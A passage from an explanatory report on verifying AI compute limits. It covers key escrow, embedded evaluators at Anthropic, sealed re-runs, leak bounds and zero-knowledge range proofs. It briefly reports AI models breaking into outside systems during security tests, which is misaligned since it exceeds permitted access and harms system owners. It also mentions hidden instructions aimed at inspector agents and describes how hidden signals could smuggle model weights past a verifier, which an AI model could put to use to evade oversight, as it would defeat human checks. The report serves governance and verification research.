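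Few people bought the devices, and the government gave up the plan within a few years. The chip also had a technical flaw. With each call it sent a short field of data that police needed to find the right key, and the receiving chip checked the field with a 16-bit code. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that a user could try random fields until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would still be encrypted, but police couldn't use the keys in escrow to decrypt it. A developer could cheat similarly by depositing an encrypted file that has the right size and format but doesn't contain the real log.

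In 1997 Harold Abelson and ten other cryptographers and computer scientists published a report on the risks of key escrow in general. They argued that escrow makes systems more complex and so easier to break, exposes keys to dishonest insiders, and concentrates secrets in places that attract attackers. A larger group made the same argument in 2015 and added that escrow prevents modern systems from protecting past messages by deleting keys after use.

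Some of these arguments are weaker for compute logs. The 1997 report considered a system for millions of users in which police wanted keys within two hours, at any time of day, without the user's knowledge. A compute escrow might serve a few dozen developers, allow ten days for each release and notify the developer. The concern about concentrated secrets applies to both systems.

### How reviewers see confidential material now

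Outsiders already read confidential records at AI companies, on terms closer to an audit than to escrow. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR also ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the same period, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

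Access to private material can change a reviewer's mind. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic claimed, though mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The published version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), includes a detailed appendix on monitoring, with a section on its limitations, but this was apparently no substitute for the examples.

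Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a subtler difference between the public and private versions of the same August report. The public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A compute report could mislead in the same way. "Below 10^25 FLOP" is true of a run at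 2 × 10^24 and of one at 9.9 × 10^24, but a small change in the counting rules could put only the second over the limit.

METR had wider access for its November assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. From August 12 to October 29, it saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR was allowed to disclose how heavily Anthropic had redacted the result, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But METR noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

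METR could deposit the unredacted assessment and its evidence in escrow, where a court or a second evaluator could examine them if someone disputed the conclusions. Competitors would still see only the public version. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) would prefer to publish as much of the evidence as possible, because outsiders can't otherwise tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra, who worked on an earlier METR investigation, accepts that redactions to protect intellectual property will prevent full transparency. Escrow would at least allow a second reader to check the redacted part later.

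Anthropic's next step is to bring evaluators into the company. In his September call for a slowdown, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started on these terms. It listed compute and training information among the commercially sensitive material that evaluators may need but the company can't publish. Six METR employees now have workspace and company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require some redactions.

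Embedded evaluators can notice that a record is missing or ask an engineer what a job code means, which a custodian can't do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Scientific American that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors need "access to people, primarily" (Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Raw logs would be similarly useless without someone to explain them, so a rule for releasing logs should also require the developer's staff to answer questions.

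Even a company that wants to hand over complete records may not know where they all are. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during security tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling transcripts for METR in August, the company discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Preparing records for an outsider revealed the gap in the first search, but nightly automatic deposits would probably reveal fewer such gaps, because nobody would be looking through the records.

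### Theft, compulsion and capture

A custodian holding every developer's logs would be a more attractive target than any single developer. In 2024 US officials said that hackers linked to China had broken into telephone companies and copied some information about court-ordered wiretaps, which existed only because the law required the companies to give police access. Attackers have also targeted evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents it considered near-misses. In March attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in May attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

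Encrypting the logs with a split key addresses much of this objection, since a thief who copies the custodian's files can't read them. The danger is greatest during a release, when someone has to see the records decrypted. A release rule that starts with a yes-or-no answer therefore protects the developer from both thieves and curious officials. Leaving the model weights out of the deposit limits the damage if these protections fail.

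Governments can also force custodians to disclose what they hold. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury subpoenaed records of international payments from Swift, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks and kept a copy of its data in the United States. The public learned of this only in 2006. Swift later changed its system so that messages within Europe stayed there, but in 2010 the EU agreed to let the Treasury request data from Europe as well. In 2013 a US court ordered the email service Lavabit to hand over an encryption key so that the FBI could monitor one customer. The same key protected all of Lavabit's roughly 400,000 users, and the owner shut the service down.

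Separate keys for each day would have limited the reach of the Lavabit order. If no country had more than two of the five keyholders, no single government could compel enough of them to decrypt the logs, though allied governments could act together. The developer's own government can usually order the developer to produce the same records, so escrow gives it limited additional access. A foreign custodian mainly adds the risk that a second government will demand the records.

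Capture is harder to prevent with technology. A custodian that the developer pays and can replace has a reason to find that no trigger has occurred. Critics make a similar complaint about embedded evaluators. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the staff and independence for the role, and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at will. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

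METR's published work is some evidence against the strongest version of this charge. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but said the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Evaluators with close ties to a company can still criticize it, although outsiders cannot tell what they chose not to pursue.

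A custodian has less room for favoritism than an evaluator, because it applies a rule instead of judging whether a model is safe. A levy on all developers could fund the custodian, and the law could forbid a developer to withdraw its logs or dismiss a keyholder during a dispute. Those protections and an appeal to a court seem sufficient for a domestic compute threshold.

Rival states may not find a custodian that both can trust. Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and had weaknesses built into its machines so that the agencies could read the messages.

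Splitting the key between states helps less than splitting it within one country. If two states hold two shares each, a neutral body holds the fifth, and any three shares can unlock the logs, a state that bribes or infiltrates the neutral body can read its rival's logs. If the rule also requires at least one share from each state, the accused state can refuse to provide one, and the accuser still can't read the logs, which is the problem escrow was supposed to prevent.

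## Re-running sampled work without exposing it

Rival states that can't agree on a custodian could leave the raw records with the developer and re-run samples of the work. A sealed machine repeats each sampled piece of work and reports only whether the result matches. A match is stronger evidence than a log entry, because a false description of the work normally won't reproduce the output. But the machine needs the weights, the code and often a customer's text, so the two sides have to agree on who builds it and what information may leave it.

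### One challenge from start to finish

Suppose the Ohio cluster serves the 200-billion-parameter model. A law firm sends it a contract of 5,400 tokens and gets back a summary of 600. Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, describes roughly how a verifier could check that summary weeks later:

1. As the summary leaves the cluster, a network tap hashes the traffic for the verifier. The developer stores the traffic with a list of what each stretch of it contained.
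2. A random draw picks the hashes that cover the summary, and the verifier sends them to the sealed machine over a one-way link.
3. The developer supplies the matching traffic, the contract, the weights, the software settings and the seed, a number that determines the model's random choices between likely words.
4. The machine hashes the traffic. If the result differs from the verifier's copy, the developer fails the challenge.
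5. The machine checks that the weights belong to a declared model, runs the model on the contract and compares the new summary with the original.
6. The machine sends the same pass or fail to both sides.

The verifier never sees the contract. The re-run takes about 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP, equivalent to a few seconds of work for one H100. The weights alone, however, would fill the memory of five H100s.

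A mismatch in step 5 is harder to interpret than a wrong hash because the developer may have described the work falsely or the hardware may have made an error. Cankaya wants both sides to find out beforehand how often honestly described work produces a mismatch, and to agree on how to investigate one.

A match shows that the declared model wrote the summary, but not that an agreement allowed this use of it. To judge whether the use was allowed, Cankaya suggests running AI "inspector agents" inside the sealed machine, though the traffic could contain instructions meant to mislead them. Checking a compute threshold doesn't require judging how the model was used.

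### Who owns the machine

One side can supply the machine while the other controls the enclosure around it. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, includes this arrangement with either side supplying the machine. It also includes zero-knowledge proofs, which need no enclosure. Baker and colleagues, as well as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider facilities whose hardware and code both sides have verified.

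| | Developer's machine, verifier's enclosure | Verifier's machine, developer's enclosure | Facility both sides have inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer could cheat | Build a machine that fakes a match | Tamper with the machine | Exploit a flaw that inspectors missed |
| How the verifier could cheat | Hide sensors in the walls | Build a machine that sends out secrets or reports false failures | Exploit a flaw that inspectors missed |
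| What could leak | Whatever power draw or radio signals reveal | Anything the machine reads, including weights and prompts | The same, if a flaw opens a way out |

To make a match hard to fake, the verifier can keep the original summary on its own small device, give the developer's machine only the inputs, and compare the results itself. The machine must also have no hidden copy of past replies. If the Ohio cluster sends 10 million tokens a second, its output for all 33 days would fit in about 60 terabytes, so the verifier would have to examine the machine's storage as well as its cables.

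The developer worries more about leaks when the machine belongs to the verifier. Cankaya's draft describes keeping hidden signals from a data center below a few kilobits per second as much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, leaking the model's 400 gigabytes of weights would take about a century, but leaking a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. The sealed machine therefore needs much stricter protection than the cluster it checks. Such protection is more practical for the machine because it may fill only three server racks.

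In a jointly inspected facility, both sides would have to be sure that the chips contain nothing unexpected. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding circuitry, and that this sabotage is hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also cites a review of electronics for warhead inspection that found no accepted way to prove a system free of vulnerabilities.

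Inspectors would at least have fewer chips to examine than in a full data center. The weights and optimizer's records for training the 200-billion-parameter model take up about 3.2 terabytes of memory, which would fit on 64 H100s. At the same efficiency as the full cluster, those 64 chips could repeat one training step in about four minutes, or a segment of 100 steps in seven hours. Repeating 299 segments, about 1% of the run, would take nearly three months.

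### Three machines instead of one

Cankaya's own design does not rely on any single chip. The developer, the verifier and a third party each bring a small cluster, built from different parts, to an isolated room in the developer's data center. All three clusters receive the same inputs and repeat the work separately, and nothing leaves the room unless the three verdicts agree. A dishonest verifier could block a correct verdict but not replace it with a false one. The protection fails if the clusters share a flaw, so they also need to run different software.

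Both sides need to inspect only simple optical parts, such as one-way links and splitters. Each verdict passes through the developer's equipment, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back. This removes anything the verifier's cluster might have hidden in the light itself, and the equipment can also change the timing. A splitter returns a copy to the verifier's cluster, which checks that the developer passed the verdict on unchanged.

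Ordinary AI chips can do the heavy calculation. A much simpler device gives them the inputs and compares the results, so only that device needs to be highly secure. Nobody has built the complete system, but Cankaya's targets are for it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors (ideally less than 1%) and to take weeks or months to deploy.

### How much a reply can hide

A developer could secretly train a model in Ohio and send out its weights a few bits at a time, hidden in the choice of words in customers' replies. The ICML proposal limits this by measuring how well permitted work predicts what the cluster sent. If the re-run gives a token probability *p*, the information left unexplained is

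unexplained bits = −log₂ *p*

A token that the re-run predicts with certainty has none.

Suppose the verifier accepts a reply of *n* tokens only if its tokens average at most *b* unexplained bits each. Every acceptable reply then has a probability of at least 2^(−*bn*). Since probabilities can't add up to more than one, there are at most 2^(*bn*) acceptable replies, and choosing among them conveys at most *bn* bits. For the 600-token summary and *b* = 0.01, the limit is six bits, or a choice among 64 summaries.

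At 10 million tokens a second, the Ohio cluster would need at least this long to send out 400 gigabytes:

| Typical probability of each token in the re-run | Unexplained bits per token | Time to send 400 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 128,000 (no prediction at all) | 17 | 5 hours |
| 50% | 1 | 4 days |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 255 days |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 7 years |
| 100% | 0 | Never |

Only counting mismatches is a weaker test. If the verifier lets 1% of tokens differ in any way, the developer can encode information in the positions of those tokens and in the tokens themselves, at an average of about 0.25 bits per output token. The transfer would then take 15 days instead of 255.

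In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested a probability-based detector on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest model, a server checked by the detector could send less than 0.5% as much hidden data as an unchecked one. With a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another, a large difference for a service that answers millions of requests.

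Their adversary is a thief who has taken over the developer's server, and the developer does the checking. They could therefore assume that the logs are trustworthy and that no information leaks through power use or timing, but a state checking a rival can't assume either.

*Defending Against Model Weight Exfiltration*, a shorter account of the work, notes that the verifier needs to know the seed. The developer should also have to commit to the seed before the model replies. Otherwise the developer could try thousands of seeds and send the reply that happened to contain its message, and every re-run would match.

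### What exists so far

A re-run of inference can now match the original exactly. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran several families of language models on unmodified software and got identical results whenever the conditions were the same, even on different chips of the same type. The exceptions came from a few routines that unpack compressed weights and add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

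To repeat a result, the verifier needs to know the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the developer split the model among chips, and the batch size (the number of requests the chips process together). Only the batch size normally changes while the model is running, so the developer has to record one extra number per forward pass.

The verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. In one part of a 4-billion-parameter model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared. Without the extra computation needed to imitate the chips, checking 3,200 replies a day from a model with 100 billion active parameters would take about three server processors, and checking ten times as many replies, with much longer texts, would take about 275. Imitation probably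 multiplies both figures by at least ten.

Exact rounding can also expose undeclared work. If a developer adds a hidden request to a batch, the rounding in the other replies usually changes. But when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size no longer affected the rounding. Some developers also use software that gives the same result for any batch size. DeepSeek reports that this reduces speed only a little, while an earlier version from Thinking Machines Lab reduced it by about 20%. With such software, a hidden request doesn't change the other replies, so the verifier would have to account for the chips' time in another way.

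Other projects re-run work inside trusted execution environments. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for clients who pay a company to fine-tune its proprietary model. The company commits to the values that pass between blocks of layers, and the client chooses which layers and training steps to re-run. *EigenAI* (2026) applies a similar idea to commercial inference, where operators put up a financial stake. Both still require trust in the chipmaker. *Verde* (2025) instead narrows a dispute to a single operation within one training or inference step, so the referee only has to compute that operation.

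The closest thing to a working version of the whole process is a pilot by Amodo, a hardware engineering company. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (summer 2026), Amodo says it was building a recomputation system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s, but gives no results. The pilot uses the method in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which compares each token with a trusted re-run from the same seed and allows for small numerical differences. According to Rinberg and colleagues, the method can detect from 300 tokens, with almost no errors, whether a provider has secretly compressed a model's weights to four bits. The startup Lucid Computing runs a separate test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes its findings, including the failures.

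Several parts of Cankaya's system do not exist yet. Researchers have built a device that scrubs hidden signals from network traffic, but not the tamper-resistant version that a treaty would probably need. The draft also leaves open how to power the sealed room securely. Nobody has published how much traffic crosses the boundary of an AI data center besides customers' requests and replies. The cost estimate for the taps assumes that total traffic is at most a hundred times the volume of those requests and replies.

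### Whether to start with inference

Recomputation is closer to ready for inference than for training, so a verifier could start with inference and test finished models directly until it can check training too. A group of a few hundred chips can serve customers on its own, so a tap has to record only the modest traffic entering and leaving the group. To check training, the verifier would have to seal off the whole cluster or tap the much faster links inside it. Baker and colleagues think taps could work on the links between servers but would be very difficult to fit to individual chips. Cankaya did not test training. Some standard training routines also add numbers in an unpredictable order, though developers can replace those routines.

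In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, Clymer doubts that the current prototypes for checking inference would slow AI development much. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning is inference, in which the model produces attempts at a task. A developer could do that on monitored chips and calculate the updates in a secret data center. The prototypes would let about 1% of output differ from the declared work without raising suspicion. Clymer thinks training would probably become impractical with current algorithms if verifiers reduced this to below 0.01%, accounted for more than 95% of the chips' computation, or erased the chips' memory every few minutes. In a later note, Clymer called such measures feasible at short notice and expected some prototypes within months.

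Exact re-runs could meet the 0.01% target for replies, if they work as well in a busy data center as in Cankaya's tests. Erasing memory looks harder. In a draft, Cankaya estimates that erasing a group of chips' working memory would take tens of minutes, and erasing the group's solid-state drives would take hours.

Starting with inference seems reasonable for an agreement that stops all large training runs, because the verifier then only has to confirm that known clusters run only inference. It is less suitable for a compute threshold. A re-run can show which model wrote a text, but not whether the developer later trained another model on it, and the EU counts the compute used to generate such training text if the developer keeps the text private. A regulator enforcing the threshold would also need to re-run parts of the declared training.

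### Small leaks and hidden chips

The verifier learns very little from each pass if a developer's work always passes. But a dishonest verifier could have its own cluster report false failures as a signal to the outside. Cankaya counts one bit for each deliberate fault and would limit how many the two sides tolerate. The verifier could send more than that by choosing which checks to fail. With 3,200 checks and up to three tolerated faults, the pattern could convey about 32 bits, which is far too little to steal a model's weights but enough to reveal the number of layers and their width. A verifier that could also change the test program by itself would learn more, so both sides should have to approve every version.

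Recomputation can't check undeclared chips, and burdensome rules could lead developers to hide more of them. When Cankaya posted the draft on LessWrong as *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, a commenter warned that developers would move serious work off monitored hardware if monitoring kept them from using their usual high-performance tools. Cankaya replied that inference software usually gives repeatable results already. This answers the worry about speed, but developers who want to hide their work would still want unmonitored chips.

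There could be many such chips. Clymer notes that past intelligence estimates of hidden weapons had a median error of 15%, and thinks it would be hard to rule out that a country had diverted 5% of its AI chips. For a company of Anthropic's estimated size, 5% would be about 60,000 H100 equivalents, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in seven weeks at 40% utilization. The chips wouldn't all have to be in one place. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of papers from the research institute where Cankaya works includes Robi Rahman's simulation study of training spread over many small sites. Rahman found that less than $4 billion of hardware, in clusters too small to trigger monitoring rules, could train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

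## What a zero-knowledge proof of threshold compliance would prove

Re-running work requires a sealed machine with access to the developer's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof would make that machine unnecessary. The developer would compute the proof on its own hardware and send it to the verifier, who could check it without seeing the log, the model or the training data.

### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

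Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Ben is color-blind and doubts that they differ. He takes one in each hand, puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If she were only guessing, her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.

This exchange has the three properties of a zero-knowledge proof. Completeness means that an honest prover succeeds, as Anna always can if the balls differ. Soundness means that a dishonest prover almost certainly fails. Zero knowledge means that Ben learns nothing except that the statement is true, so he still doesn't know which ball is red. *SoK*, a survey of range proofs (Christ, Baldimtsi and colleagues, 2024), defines zero knowledge through a simulator, a procedure that produces a convincing record of the exchange without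 knowing the secret. Ben could write such a record himself, because he knows when he swapped the balls, so Anna's answers can't have taught him anything beyond the fact that the balls differ.

A regulator would want a proof it can file and check later. The developer can produce one by replacing Ben's random choices with a hash of its own earlier messages. In practice, the developer can't control the hash's value.

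Proofs about compute could support three statements that are easy to confuse.

| Statement | What the verifier needs besides the proof |
|---|---|
| The figures in this committed log add up to less than 10^26 FLOP | Evidence that the log is true |
| This model came from this training procedure on this committed data, using that much compute | Commitments made before training, and an independent witness |
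| The developer did no other large training | An inventory of all its chips, and an account of what they did |

### Adding up a log without reading it

The developer with 28,000 chips logged 48 jobs totaling 21.5 million chip-hours. At full 16-bit speed, each chip performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so 10^26 FLOP would take at least 27.8 million chip-hours. If all the work was in 16-bit arithmetic, the developer only has to prove that its total is at most 27.7 million chip-hours.

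It first publishes a Pedersen commitment to each job's hours:

commitment = g^hours × h^salt

Here g and h are public elements of a number system in which nobody knows a practical way to work back from a power to its exponent. Unlike salted hashes, these commitments can be combined:

(g^a × h^r) × (g^b × h^s) = g^(a+b) × h^(r+s)

The verifier multiplies the 48 commitments to get a commitment to the total, without learning any of the hours. It then calculates a commitment to the margin, which is 27.7 million minus the total. The developer must prove that the margin is not negative with a range proof, which shows that a committed number lies between two limits.

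In units of 100,000 chip-hours, the limit is 277, the total is 215 and the margin is 62, or 00111110 in binary. The developer commits to each of the eight binary digits and proves that together they represent the committed margin. It also proves that each digit *b* is 0 or 1, by committing to another number *a* and showing that *a* + *b* = 1 and *a* × *b* = 0. Eight binary digits can only represent numbers from 0 to 255, so the verifier learns that the margin isn't negative without learning its value.

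If the total were 300, the margin would be −23. Because the arithmetic wraps around, as in the three-digit sums that let companies add up secret figures, −23 would appear as a number nearly 80 digits long and wouldn't fit into eight binary digits. Each job also needs its own range proof, because the developer could otherwise invent a job of minus 10 million chip-hours to lower the total. Christ and colleagues describe the same trick in cryptocurrencies, where negative payments would let a user create coins.

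These proofs are small and quick to produce and check. In *Bulletproofs*, Bünz, Bootle and colleagues (2018) measured a proof about one 64-bit number at 675 bytes. It took 29 milliseconds to produce and 3.9 milliseconds to check on a single processor thread. The developer needs 49 range proofs, one for each job and one for the margin. A bundle of 64 is 1,060 bytes and takes 1.6 seconds to produce and 0.11 seconds to check. Bulletproofs+, a later version, shortens the single proof to 576 bytes, according to *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026). If the log instead had one entry per chip-hour, one thread working at the speed measured for the largest bundle would take about six days to produce the proofs and about nine hours to check them.

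Unlike some other proof systems, Bulletproofs doesn't need a trusted party to generate its public parameters. But mistakes in the details can be serious. Bünz and colleagues thank a reader for finding a critical vulnerability in the instructions an earlier version of their paper gave for replacing the verifier's random choices with a hash.

The committed number would also stay secret after the proof stopped being reliable evidence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of stablecoins, explains that a large quantum computer could make a Pedersen commitment fit a false number. Regulators would therefore have to stop accepting new proofs of this kind once such computers existed. But no amount of computing power could recover the committed number from the commitment alone, so a rival that archived the commitments for decades would gain nothing.

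### A valid proof about a false log

A developer that logs the Texas run as 2.5 million chip-hours instead of 12.5 million can produce an equally valid proof, because soundness guarantees only that the committed figures add up as stated.

Bitcoin exchanges face a related problem when they want to prove they can cover their customers' balances without publishing those balances. Bünz and colleagues discuss Provisions, a protocol for this that uses range proofs to keep an exchange from inserting fake accounts with negative balances. In Provisions, customers can also check that the exchange included their own balance, and the bitcoins are visible on a public ledger, but a compute log has neither safeguard.

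A trustworthy meter on each chip could supply the missing evidence. If each chip signed a commitment to its operation count instead of the count itself, the verifier could combine the 16,000 commitments from Texas and check a single range proof. The verifier would learn that the cluster stayed below 10^26 FLOP, but not the exact total.

A proof about a company's total is also useless for a large company. Anthropic's monthly total would exceed 10^26 FLOP even if no single run did. The company would have to prove that each job was below the limit, but range proofs alone can't show that two jobs didn't train the same model.

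### Proving how a model was trained

A proof of training connects the compute to a particular model. In the definition from Garg, Goel and colleagues' *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, the trainer commits to the data and random numbers used in training. The trainer then gives the verifier a commitment to the finished model and a proof that the stated procedure produces this model from that data. The verifier can also supply the random numbers, so the trainer can't choose convenient ones.

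The data and weights stay hidden, but the verifier receives the architecture, the number of steps and the batch size. The verifier can use the rule of thumb to calculate the training compute from these details, but they also reveal much of what the developer wanted to keep from competitors.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, published in June 2026, propose a design that hides the architecture as well. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights, a private description of one training step and a list of claims, such as a maximum number of FLOP. The private description includes the architecture, number formats and batch size. A public checking program reads it inside the proof and updates a running total:

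total after step t = total after step t − 1 + FLOP in step t

The proof is valid only if the new total is at or below the declared maximum, so the developer has to choose the maximum before it starts.

The verifier still sees the number of training steps, the sizes of the proofs, which steps it checked and whether they passed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that an outsider could infer the number of layers and the model's approximate scale. Their design also makes the running total public, which seems to reveal more than necessary. Dividing a total of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP by 2.8 million steps gives 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP per step. A competitor who guessed a batch size of 4 to 8 million tokens could then estimate that the model has roughly 130 to 270 billion parameters. Committing to the running total and attaching a range proof should prevent this calculation.

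The design checks only a sample of steps, so a single false step would probably go undetected. Concealing a large amount of compute is harder, because it affects many steps. If the developer secretly trained on twice the declared data, opening the inputs to seven random steps would expose it with 99% probability. For 10% more data, reaching the same probability would take 49 openings. A network tap would reveal extra steps, because the chips would exchange data more often than declared. The tap would also provide evidence that the declared run took place, since a developer could otherwise commit to figures for a run that never happened.

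Even a complete proof of these steps might not cover all the compute that counts under the law. Suppose a tenth of the 15 trillion training tokens came from another 200-billion-parameter model, and the developer kept one in ten of the tokens that model generated. Generating all of them, including those discarded, would have taken 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a third as much as the training run. The EU counts this compute if the data is not public, but a proof that starts from the finished dataset leaves it out.

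Some "proofs of training" don't measure compute at all. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs of every training step from proofs that a saved model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a proof of the second kind for language models. That proof would be of little use to a regulator enforcing a compute threshold, because developers can reach the same score with very different amounts of compute.

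### Why the absence of other training needs an inventory

Proofs about the work a developer declares can't show that it did no other work. A developer could secretly train a second model, leave it out of every commitment, and still produce valid proofs about the first. Scher and Thiergart therefore start by locating the chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise relies on compute accounting to support claims that a developer did not do something.

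Zero-knowledge proofs could make the accounting more private. A run above 10^25 FLOP would need at least 1.4 million chip-hours, even at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic. If the developer with 28,000 chips proves that its unexplained time is at most 1.3 million chip-hours, the verifier can rule out a whole run of that size in that time without learning that the actual figure is 0.7 million.

The conclusion holds only for the chips in the inventory, and only if the log describes their work correctly. The developer could still have trained a model during some of the 6 million chip-hours it attributes to customer service in Ohio. The proof protects the details of how the developer used its chips, but the developer can't keep the size of its fleet secret from the verifier, because someone has to compare the inventory with actual chips.

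### Whether cryptography alone could rule out other work

*Notes on Software-Based Compute-Usage Verification*, a December 2025 post on LessWrong, discusses whether the owner of a known chip could prove cryptographically that it does little besides permitted work. The author calls the post unpolished and thinks it is fairly likely to contain major errors.

The post begins with a chip that is supposed to be idle. The verifier fills 99% of the chip's memory with random data and asks for the data back at the end. Until then, the owner can use only the remaining 1%, unless it moves the data elsewhere. The post's rounded figures for an H100 are 100 gigabytes of memory and a connection of 0.1 gigabytes per second, so filling one chip's memory would take more than 16 minutes.

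In a faster version, the verifier sends the chip only a short seed, from which the chip slowly computes enough data to fill its memory. The verifier then keeps asking questions whose answers depend on all of that data. A chip that had deleted a substantial part of it could not recompute that part before the deadline.

The owner might cheat by storing the data on a disk or having the main processor calculate the answers. The author thinks the limited speed of the disk connection could prevent the use of a disk but is less sure about the processor. The post also leaves clusters for later work, although a neighboring chip in a cluster might be the most convenient place to store the data. The test therefore depends on physical facts about memory, processors and cables that cryptography can't establish.

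Allowing useful work is much harder. The post suggests scrambling the chip's memory and giving the owner an obfuscated program, one nobody can understand, that performs each permitted step on the scrambled data. With known methods, this would require vastly more time and memory than the post's goal of at most doubling both. The author also doubts that the problem is worth solving in this form, and suggests putting the chips in a data center in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would jointly set up each one. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) are exploring a more modest use of computational tests, which is to estimate how busy a graphics chip is when its own readings can't be trusted. For now, a verifier that wants to rule out other work needs physical evidence as well as proofs.

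### What yes-or-no answers reveal

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that its statement is true, but that is still information, as are the answers from an escrow custodian's program. Suppose a verifier knows that the developer used between 0 and 27.7 million chip-hours. It asks whether the total is below 13.85 million and gets a no, then asks about 20.8 million, and keeps halving the remaining range. After ten answers, it knows that the total lies between 21.48 and 21.51 million. The range has shrunk by a factor of 1,024, even though every proof is perfectly zero-knowledge. According to Christ and colleagues, the first range proofs were part of a protocol for revealing a secret number bit by bit.

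A developer above the limit gains little by refusing to provide a proof. An honest developer below the limit can produce one in seconds, so a refusal suggests that the developer is over it.

Asking about a single threshold repeatedly can also reveal the cluster's size. If the verifier asks every day whether the 33-day run is still below 10^25 FLOP, the answer changes on day 19. Anyone who knows the starting date and assumes 400 trillion operations per second per chip can conclude that the cluster has between about 15,200 and 16,100 chips. The number of commitments can also reveal information, since 48 commitments suggest 48 jobs. The developer could hide the number of jobs by adding empty entries until every report has the same length.

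The mathematics doesn't limit what a verifier may ask. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which auditors can request the result of any function of the committed data and model. This is useful for an investigation, but an auditor could also ask for the model's width.

The law should therefore set the thresholds and the dates, and require the same questions for every developer. If a regulator asks once per finished model whether the model used less than 10^25 FLOP and whether it used less than 10^26, the regulator learns only which of three bands the model falls into. Further questions could require a judge's approval and a written reason. All regulators that share answers should share a single limit on questions, because ten agencies asking one question each can learn as much as one agency asking ten.

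## The cost of zero-knowledge proofs of training

A developer can prove in seconds that a few dozen logged figures add up to less than a threshold. Proving that a model came from a declared training run is much harder, because the proof has to cover the training calculations, about 1.8 × 10^25 of them in the 33-day run. With every system built so far, producing such a proof takes far longer than doing the calculations.

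### Why a proof takes more work than the computation

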